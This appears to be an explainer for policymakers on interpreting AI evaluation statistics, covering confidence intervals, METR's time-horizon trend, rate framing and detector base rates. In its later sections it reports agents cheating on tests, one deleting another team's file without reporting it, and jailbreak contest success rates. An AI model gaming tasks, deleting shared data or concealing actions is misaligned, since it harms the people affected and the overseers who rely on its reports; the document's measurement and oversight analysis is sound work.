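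Prediction intervals suit this game because the outcome depends on a single slide. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may care more about the average over a large group. If a tax office uses a model to check a million returns, an error rate one percentage point lower means 10,000 fewer errors, however unpredictable each return may be. The confidence interval is the right one for that decision. But a doctor asking whether the better-scoring model will give the better answer for the next patient needs to see how much single answers vary.

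The participants were members of the public, but expertise does not seem to prevent the error. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Each person saw the same findings with the precision of the averages, the variation in outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the precision could overestimate the effects significantly. Those who saw both perceived the results more accurately, and their other impressions of the results were, on average, unchanged.

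Eckles (2023), in *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, accepts that experts make this mistake but doubts one of the measures both teams used, which asked people how often a random outcome with the treatment would beat a random outcome without it. He argues that this "probability of superiority" can be a poor guide to decisions, and his example applies equally well to AI models. Suppose an old model scores 5, 1 and 3 on three tasks, and a new one scores 0, 2 and 4. The new model does better on two of the three tasks. Yet if we pick one score at random from each model, the new model's is higher only a third of the time. Its average is also lower, at 2 instead of 3, because it did much worse on the first task. An overseer who counts only wins, by either method, misses how much each win or loss matters.

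### Alternatives to error bars

Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting individual data points next to the averages, such as a dot for each severity score. A commenter on Eckles's post noted that with 800 points, the dots in this kind of plot blurred together, so larger tests need a chart of the distribution instead.

Animated samples show variation by letting readers watch how often one option beats the other. In the boulder experiments, they worked about as well as prediction intervals, though an earlier study had found the animations more accurate. Their drawback is that they don't work on paper.

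A quantile dotplot shows possible outcomes as equally likely dots. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so readers can judge a probability by counting dots. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared dotplots with 95% intervals, smooth density curves and animated samples. Online workers played a fantasy sports game in which they estimated how often a new player would improve their team's score and decided whether to pay for that player. Each worker saw only one type of display, once with lines marking the averages and once without, over 32 main rounds.

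Dotplots produced the least biased estimates but not the best decisions. When outcomes varied little, density curves without marked averages led to unbiased decisions. When outcomes varied more, decisions were substantially biased with every display. Marking the averages made little difference to estimates, but in most cases it made decisions slightly worse. Most people said they judged by the distance between the two distributions and ignored their widths, and many changed strategy partway through. Designers therefore can't assume that readers will use a chart as intended.

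### Does showing uncertainty cost trust?

A company or regulator may worry that publishing a range will make its figures look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, people read a figure about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

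Across all four experiments, ranges slightly lowered trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. Vague sentences lowered both, especially trust in the number. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not convey that the figure was uncertain. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers rated an article on unemployment. Giving the rate as 3.9% with a range ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") made it seem less certain without measurably reducing trust.

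Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, using COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. Their second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, found no loss of trust from a range. But people who saw the range did not rate the figure as more uncertain than people who saw none, so trust may have held steady partly because readers took no notice of the range. Neither study found that admitting uncertainty increased trust.

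Leaving out the evidence can also create false beliefs. *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats* (McDowell and Kause, 2021) reports an online experiment on medical treatments. The experiment found no harm from giving a range instead of a single figure, whether in a table, a bar graph or a set of icons. People told only that evidence was lacking still guessed that the treatment would improve outcomes by 30% to 50% compared with a placebo.

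The trust experiments used news stories and official statistics, so a company promoting its own model might get a different reaction. A small loss of trust in an uncertain number is also reasonable, since the reader has learned something about its limits. Readers may also notice a range without taking in its width, which is a bigger problem. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people rated the figure as about equally uncertain. A benchmark report that gives "74.9% (71.0% to 78.8%)" should therefore add that a rival scoring 74.5% could be the better model.

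## Reading a trend line of AI progress

To estimate how soon today's rules will be out of date, a legislator needs a trend line rather than a comparison of two models. Each point on the line is as uncertain as any other test result. The reader also has to judge how steep the line is and how far to extend it, and the choice of vertical axis affects both judgements.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

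On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so going from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much space as going from 9 hours to 10. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so every doubling takes up the same space, whether it is from 1 hour to 2 or from 8 hours to 16. The point halfway between 1 hour and 16 hours is therefore 4 hours on a logarithmic axis and 8.5 hours on a linear one.

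A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, for example by doubling every year. Exponential growth appears as a steepening curve on a linear axis and as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Suppose that AI models can now complete tasks that take a person 5 hours, and that this length keeps doubling. After 24 months it will be

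5 × 2^(24/7) ≈ 54 hours if it doubles every 7 months, or

5 × 2^(24/4) = 320 hours if it doubles every 4 months.

One forecast is for tasks that take just over one 40-hour work week, and the other is for tasks that take eight such weeks. The table gives the height of each value on two charts of the same size.

| Task length | Linear axis, 0 to 320 hours | Logarithmic axis, 1 second to 320 hours |
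|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (today) | 2% of the way up | 70% |
| 54 hours (7-month doubling) | 17% | 87% |
| 320 hours (4-month doubling) | 100% | 100% |

On the logarithmic chart, the two forecasts end fairly close together, and a reader who judges by height alone could mistake a sixfold difference for a minor one. The linear chart makes the difference obvious, but it compresses everything up to today into the bottom 2% of its height, including whatever evidence there is for either doubling time.

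Doubling times can also mislead, because a small change in doubling time can mean a large change in yearly growth. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year, which is 3.3 for 7 months, 8 for 4 months and 10 for 3.6 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses yearly multiples for this reason, and puts growth on one AI benchmark at about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year recently.

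### Why people guess too low

When people extend an exponential curve, they tend to make it much too straight. In March 2020, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar asked online workers in 43 countries to predict the spread of COVID-19 (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020). Each person saw three weekly case counts from an unnamed country and guessed the next two, with a bonus for guesses within 5% of the truth. For the later phase of the outbreaks, the true counts averaged 17,450 in the fourth week and 55,934 in the fifth. The median guesses were 9,500, which was almost half too low, and 18,000, which was about two thirds too low.

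The guesses curved upwards, but they were closer to a straight line than to the real course of the disease. People with a stronger bias also reported taking fewer precautions, but this is a correlation, and the bias may not have been the reason.

Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned people to see case counts as a graph or as plain numbers, and those who saw numbers showed less of the bias. The results were preliminary, and the participants were members of the public predicting an epidemic, so officials reading about AI may not benefit as much. The experiment also did not compare linear with logarithmic axes. Still, writing out a trend in numbers takes little effort. A 4-month doubling from 5 hours gives 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 hours over two years, which makes the size of the last few increases easy to see.

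### How METR builds its time-horizon graph

The best-known trend line of AI progress comes from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR introduced it in March 2025, and it soon reached policymakers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip), an explainer for policy readers, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says it also helped stir up campaigns to slow AI development, whose supporters include US senator Bernie Sanders.

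To build the graph, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks from these fields, usually with about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n values. For example, times of 1, 2 and 4 hours have a geometric mean of 2 hours, slightly less than their ordinary average, because a geometric mean gives less weight to slow attempts. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, and used an expert's figure instead.

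METR next runs each model on the same tasks, normally six times per task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. For each model it fits a curve that links the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). This value is the model's 50% time horizon. METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert this long. METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic axis against the model's release date.

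The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Suppose β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 4 hours. Setting p to 80% makes the left side 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours ÷ 2^(1.39/0.6), or about 48 minutes. Because two parameters fix the whole curve, the 80% figure isn't a fully separate measurement. One of the graph's creators, writing for METR, points out that doing better on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

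### What the hours on the axis mean

A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A board member who misses this might try to control risk by limiting how long a model runs, although a model with a 2-hour horizon could finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. The mistake is easy to make because the axis is marked in hours and because the title of the original announcement, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), doesn't specify that "long" refers to human time.

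A model is unreliable on tasks at its 50% horizon, and its failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks rather than spread evenly across them. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely: in 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's type of curve would predict if the runs were independent. A model that fails a task will therefore often fail it again, so a procurement officer needs to know which tasks a model can do as well as how many.

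Some work is worth handing to an AI model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Another mistake is to apply a result about software to all work. In follow-up research, METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight. One of METR's researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR warned in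 its original announcement that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill work such as remote executive assistance.

These faults are in the chart or the text around it. An axis label such as "human working time for software tasks that the model completes half the time" would prevent most of them.

### How precise the points are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of this range is about 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. If time horizons double every 4 months, the field would need 14 months to progress that far. A METR researcher admits they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

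A logarithmic axis makes this uncertainty look smaller than it is. In hours, the interval extends five times as far above the estimate as below it, but on a logarithmic axis the upper part of the error bar is only about one and a half times as long as the lower part. The entire bar would take up about a sixth of the height of the logarithmic chart in the table above.

Uncertainty grew as models improved, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally and finds counts of solved tasks more informative. The suite had 19 tasks rated at more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. In May 2026,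 METR added a warning to the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Small choices in the analysis matter more when long tasks are scarce. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. METR also re-estimated 14 models when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. That is reassuring about the intervals, but the revisions also show that a 10% lead on this graph is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

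The slope of the trend line is much more certain than any single model's time horizon. The horizons range from seconds to many hours, so the trend would hardly change if GPT-2's were three seconds instead of half a second. METR's researcher considers the long-run doubling time the graph's main result and any particular model's horizon secondary. The choice of success curve doesn't seem to matter much either. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many other curves also produce an exponential trend.

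### Equal steps are not equal gains

In METR's trend, the length of tasks that models could complete half the time doubled roughly every seven months. The news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, 2026) turned this into the claim that AI is "getting twice as good" at that rate. To say how much better a model has become, we would need a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI, whether the chart plots benchmark scores or anything else.

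Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested part of this assumption on METR's data for 26 models. METR's method assumes that multiplying a task's human time by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and tested both on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for models than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the graph.

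The correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original intervals. The correction is still consistent with exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's original points. The heights on METR's graph may therefore track the models' ability on these tasks well, even where the hours printed beside them are wrong.

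Longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same beyond the present range, which ends at about 30 hours. A jump from 40 hours to 400 might be easy or extremely hard, and it would look the same on the graph either way.

### Disputes over the human times

Changing a graph's labels or axes cannot correct bad measurements. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI news site Transformer, Witkin argues that METR's data on how long people took to complete the tasks are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited the engineers it timed mainly through its staff's professional contacts. In the largest part of the original suite, it had about three successful timings per task. It paid people by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, and Witkin thinks this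 encouraged most of them to work slowly.

Witkin's best evidence comes from METR's tests on its own software. The engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people METR had hired, so a task plotted as five hours on the graph might take one hour for someone who knows the job. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks in this part of the suite had public solutions, which models may have memorised.

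If every human time is too long by the same factor, all the points on the graph should be lower by the same distance, and the slope of the trend line stays the same. Errors that grow with task length change the slope. Suppose METR times one-minute tasks correctly, but a specialist needs only 4 hours for a task rated at 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. The correct time in minutes is then roughly the rated time to the power of 0.8 (960^0.8 ≈ 243), so a 4-month doubling time becomes 4 / 0.8 = 5 months. Witkin expects an error in this direction, because specialists may save more time on long tasks than on short ones.

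*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long humans take on each task. Witkin had pointed out that METR's intervals treat these times as exact. Including their uncertainty made the intervals 14% wider, much less than his criticism suggests. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. This counts against Witkin's claim that the graph overstates the models' abilities.

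The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It could still be wrong if stronger engineers took on the harder tasks, but this remains untested, and only METR has the data to check. METR's researcher acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones. If those estimates were consistently off, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

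METR's defenders also point out that its research in other fields found similar exponential trends. Witkin, the graph's critic, answered in a reply to readers at Transformer that the other benchmarks share its faults. Many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Witkin's evidence is a good reason to distrust the graph's figures in hours, particularly as a guide to replacing experienced staff, but a much weaker reason to doubt that models have improved quickly on tasks of this kind.

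### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

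Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models more open-ended work. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A legislator who sees only the rising line would miss these results, which matter a great deal for judging whether AI can run a research programme by itself.

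Press coverage also misreported the original trend. Newsroom America and Faisal both state that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, which makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like almost no change. METR's 2025 announcement gave a doubling time of about seven months. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 raises growth from 3.3-fold a year to 10-fold.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such checks.

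### Extending the line

Readers who see a straight trend line on a chart may assume it will continue. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's data. All four fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential curve. In 2025 it found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and it has seen no sign of growth levelling off. But a good fit to past data doesn't show when a trend will end. METR's researcher notes that changing one assumption about how quickly growth accelerates can move an influential forecast of when AI will automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

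Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is even for a specialist to extrapolate a trend line. In January 2026 she used past doubling times to predict a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, which lies between her two guesses, although METR had changed the tasks by then. She had allowed for exponential growth from the start but was unsure which doubling time to use.

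Cotra also doubts that very long horizons mean much. Debugging one fault may take an hour and be impossible to divide usefully, but a year-long software project is largely a collection of shorter jobs. A model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any size, with other models acting as managers. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole. If it did work, an overseer would learn very little from whether a model's horizon was one month or three years.

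*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extended trends with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours comes from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units, not from a measurement by METR. When Naam compares the same models instead of the most advanced ones, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

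Gaps of this size fit METR's warning that horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. They may also partly reflect impossible tasks, an objection that Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of a company's short requests were impossible for anyone, no model could succeed on 80% of them, so even the most capable model would have an 80% horizon close to zero. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extended trend between June and October. Impossible tasks are a weaker explanation for this, because a fixed difference between office work and benchmarks would not slow growth. Four months at one company is a short record, but data of this kind could show whether the trend holds outside METR's tests.

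A trend line drawn through the points also influences how people read a chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the anonymous author dprkay (2026) redrew a different METR graph, of scores for Anthropic's models, with several other lines and with none. dprkay felt that the original line framed the data too strongly. The points also fitted a sudden jump followed by faster growth quite well. An overseer who receives a chart with a single line can ask for the points alone, and for forecasts in hours that assume at least two different doubling times.

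## Reading failure rates and rare harms

A trend line shows how quickly models gain abilities. To decide whether a model is safe enough to use, an overseer also needs to know how often it does harm. That rate is usually small, and some accurate ways of writing it can worry readers much more than others.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often models cheat, meaning that they take a shortcut instead of doing a task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8%. A Ukrainian news story, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic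 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### Relative and absolute change

An absolute change is one rate minus another, and a relative change is that difference divided by the starting rate. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review by van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a treatment that lowers the risk of death from 15% to 12%. The absolute reduction is 3 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 3/15, or 20%. Doctors would have to treat about 33 patients (1/0.03) to prevent one death.

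The same arithmetic gives at least five ways to compare the two models.

| Statement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Fable cheated about five times as often as Astra | 4.1 / 0.8 |
| Astra cheated 80% less often than Fable | (4.1 − 0.8) / 4.1 |
| Fable's cheating rate was 3.3 percentage points higher | 4.1 − 0.8 |
| Fable cheated in 33 more runs per 1,000 | 0.033 × 1,000 |
| Using Astra instead of Fable prevents one case of cheating in every 30 runs | 1 / 0.033 |

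The relative figures don't show how common cheating is, since a rise from 1 run in a million to 5 in a million is also fivefold. The absolute gap sounds small, even though a company with a million runs a month would have 33,000 more cases of cheating each month with Fable if its work resembled Gray Swan's tests. An overseer who has both rates on the same base, 8 in 1,000 and 41 in 1,000, can work out both the relative and the absolute difference.

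A ratio of two small rates is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on very few events. If each model had 1,000 independent runs, the rates would come from 8 and 41 cases of cheating, and the 95% interval for "five times as often" would run from about 2.4 to 11 times. Gray Swan's overview doesn't give the number of runs per model, so an overseer would have to ask for it.

Printing every version of a statistic side by side may not help. In one experiment that van de Water and colleagues reviewed, healthy volunteers saw a treatment's benefit stated in one of four ways and then in all four together, and they found the combined presentation more confusing. In another study, 86% of cancer patients correctly interpreted an absolute risk of relapse, but only 47% could work out a relative reduction from an absolute one. The reviewers rated both studies as low quality.

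### Harm and success

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, about five times as often. If a report instead gives the share of runs without cheating, the figures are 99.2% and 95.9%, which both look excellent and differ by only about 3%.

This choice affects experts too, as Elting and colleagues found with their tables of failure rates and response rates. McGettigan and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of framing in *The effects of information framing on the practices of physicians* (1999). In simple scenarios, doctors viewed a treatment most favourably when its results were presented as relative reductions or as gains. The effect could shrink or disappear when doctors also had to consider costs or possible harms, and none of the trials measured what doctors did with real patients. A regulator's decision also involves many other considerations, so framing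 may affect it less than it affects answers to a short questionnaire.

Van de Water and colleagues found that framing also changed which treatment people chose, mostly in studies of patients and healthy volunteers. In one small study, 25 of 26 patients preferred the positive version. Board members may well prefer it too, but that doesn't justify leaving out the failures. A report can give both numbers, as in "8 runs in 1,000 involved cheating and 992 did not". The evidence that this helps is weak. In one experiment, people answered slightly more accurately when graphs showed both numbers than when they showed only the number of people affected, but the difference could have been due to chance.

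### Percentages and counts of cases

A probability of 20% equals a natural frequency of 20 in 100, but clinicians who assess violent patients react to the two differently. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read case summaries of hospital patients with mental disorders and judged how likely each was to harm someone within six months of discharge. They perceived a much higher risk when the researchers stated a patient's dangerousness as a frequency than as a comparable probability.

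*Communicating Violence Risk*, a later paper on the same effect, reports that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind.

Nobody can say how worried a clinician should be about a 20% risk, so the study can't show whether counts alarm people too much or percentages alarm them too little. It does suggest that an overseer should not compare one company's "2%" with another's "20 in 1,000". Ancker and colleagues found that the form "1 in X" changes how large a probability seems. This form also gives the safer model the bigger number, since Astra's rate becomes 1 in 125 and Fable's becomes 1 in 24.

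The response scale also influenced clinicians, who gave lower probabilities when it had more options at the low end, even after the researchers taught them how to make such judgements. A regulator who asks a panel to estimate the chance of a serious incident could lower the answers just by splitting a box marked "under 10%" into several narrower ranges.

Changing how experts present a risk doesn't always change how people judge it. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 study of how jurors judge a defendant's risk of violence. Adding visual aids and examples of how common violence is changed neither the risk jurors perceived nor their decisions. However, these jurors saw the extra material alongside the numbers, whereas the clinicians saw one format or the other.

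### What a detector's flag means

Natural frequencies have a stronger advantage when a reader has to combine several probabilities. Suppose a company monitors its model with a detector that catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and that 1 session in 1,000 is bad. Many readers would guess that most flagged sessions are bad. With percentages, finding the true share requires Bayes' rule:

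P(bad | flag) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 4.3%.

With counts, finding the share of a detector's flags that are correct takes one addition and one division. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 good sessions. Only 90 of the 2,088 flags, or about 4%, are correct.

In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people solve problems of this kind much more often with natural frequencies than with percentages. Natural frequencies are counts that follow a single group from the start. The statement "The detector flags 90 of every 100 bad sessions and 2 of every 100 good ones" counts two separate groups and leaves out how rare bad sessions are, so it helps readers no more than percentages would.

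The answer depends mainly on how common bad sessions are, which a company may not know.

| Bad sessions | Correct flags per 100,000 sessions | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

A company that tests its detector on sessions of which half are bad will find that 98% of flags are right, and could honestly publish that figure. In a service where 1 session in 1,000 is bad, the same detector would put 22 false alarms on an alert panel for every real one. Catching every bad session would raise the share of correct flags only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting false flags from 2% of good sessions to 0.2% would instead raise it to 31%.

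A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful. In this example, a flagged session is 43 times as likely to be bad as an average one, and only about 1 in 9,800 unflagged sessions is bad. That justifies reviewing the flagged session, but not closing the user's account.

### Graphs compared with plain text

Designers often show counts as pictures, such as a pictograph of 100 small figures with some coloured in. Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of different visual presentations on the public’s comprehension of prognostic information*, tested whether this helps. They ran two online trials with members of the Australian public, one about children's ear infections (417 people in the analysis) and one about tennis elbow (433). Each person saw a bar graph, a pictograph, a line graph or text alone, and answered six questions with the display still in view.

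The text groups averaged 3.7 correct answers in both trials. After adjusting for age, education and health literacy, the researchers found that no graph did significantly better than text at the strict threshold they had set for multiple comparisons. The three graphs differed from one another by less than one full question, the smallest difference the researchers considered meaningful.

Pictographs came closest, with gains of 0.40 and 0.38 of a question in the two trials. The pooled gain was 0.39, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.13 to 0.65, so pictographs probably help a little. But even the best group in either trial averaged only 4.25 out of 6. Bar graphs were the most popular format in both trials, although they did no better than text.

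Earlier studies disagree about how well text works. In one that van de Water and colleagues reviewed, people read survival figures less accurately from text than from charts, but in another, cancer patients said that words and numbers were easier to understand than graphs. Both Australian trials also dealt with common outcomes, such as how many children in 100 still have earache after a few days. They don't show which format works best for a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000, where a pictograph would need 100,000 icons to show a single case. A clear sentence is a reasonable default for an AI report, and choosing the right counts matters more than choosing how to display them.

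### Choosing the denominator

A rate also depends on what the evaluator divides by. Gray Swan defines its cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports the result as cheating in "0.8% of scenarios", which can't be right, because even one scenario out of 25 is 4%.

Very different patterns of failure can also produce the same average. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembles the one bad scenario should avoid the first model, but couldn't tell this from the average.

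The same results can look mild or alarming depending on the denominator. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each. With ordinary instructions, the models passed about 210 of the 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes involved cheating. That is 37% of passes, or 15% of all attempts. A buyer deciding how far to trust a pass needs the 37% figure, while the 15% figure is the right one for estimating how often a model will pass a task by cheating.

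Kouremetis compares the 37% with an audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs for a benchmark called Cybench. If those logs include failed attempts, the 15% is the fairer comparison. That is still about fifty times higher than NIST's figure, but the two projects differed in other ways besides their denominators, so the gap doesn't show how much cheating has grown.

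Attack tests can report success rates per message or per person. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their safety rules. They succeeded with 2.8% of 5.7 million messages, and 1,179 of them (26%) succeeded at least once. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, a participant would need only about 25 messages for an even chance of success. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet about three quarters never succeeded, although some of them may have sent only a few. Success evidently depends heavily on who is attacking, so a regulator worried about skilled attackers should ask for results per person as well as per message.

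Some counts have no usable denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving and classes 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. That percentage is a share of unverified reports. Nobody knows how many uses the reports came from, so it can't show how often agents misbehave. The number of reports could rise simply because more people use agents or post about them. Such a collection is still useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for.

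### When a test finds no failures

A report that gives a failure rate of 0% can seem to settle the matter. The usual formula for the standard error even gives zero when the measured rate is zero, as if there were no uncertainty. The rule of three gives a better limit. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

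p ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 tests without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be about 1%. A model with that rate would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. In a million uses like the tests, it would fail about 10,000 times.

If a model has no failures in 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, though it may be far lower. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. Three hundred rewordings of one dangerous request are closer to one test than to 300 independent ones. An overseer can ask the developer to replace "0%" with "no failures in 300 tests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1%".

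### Test rates and rates in ordinary use

Evaluators often choose test cases because they are difficult or dangerous. In Gray Swan's test of chemical weapons misuse, attackers have a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt. Hardly any users ask for help with chemical weapons, so this does not mean that the model gives such help in 1.4% of its conversations.

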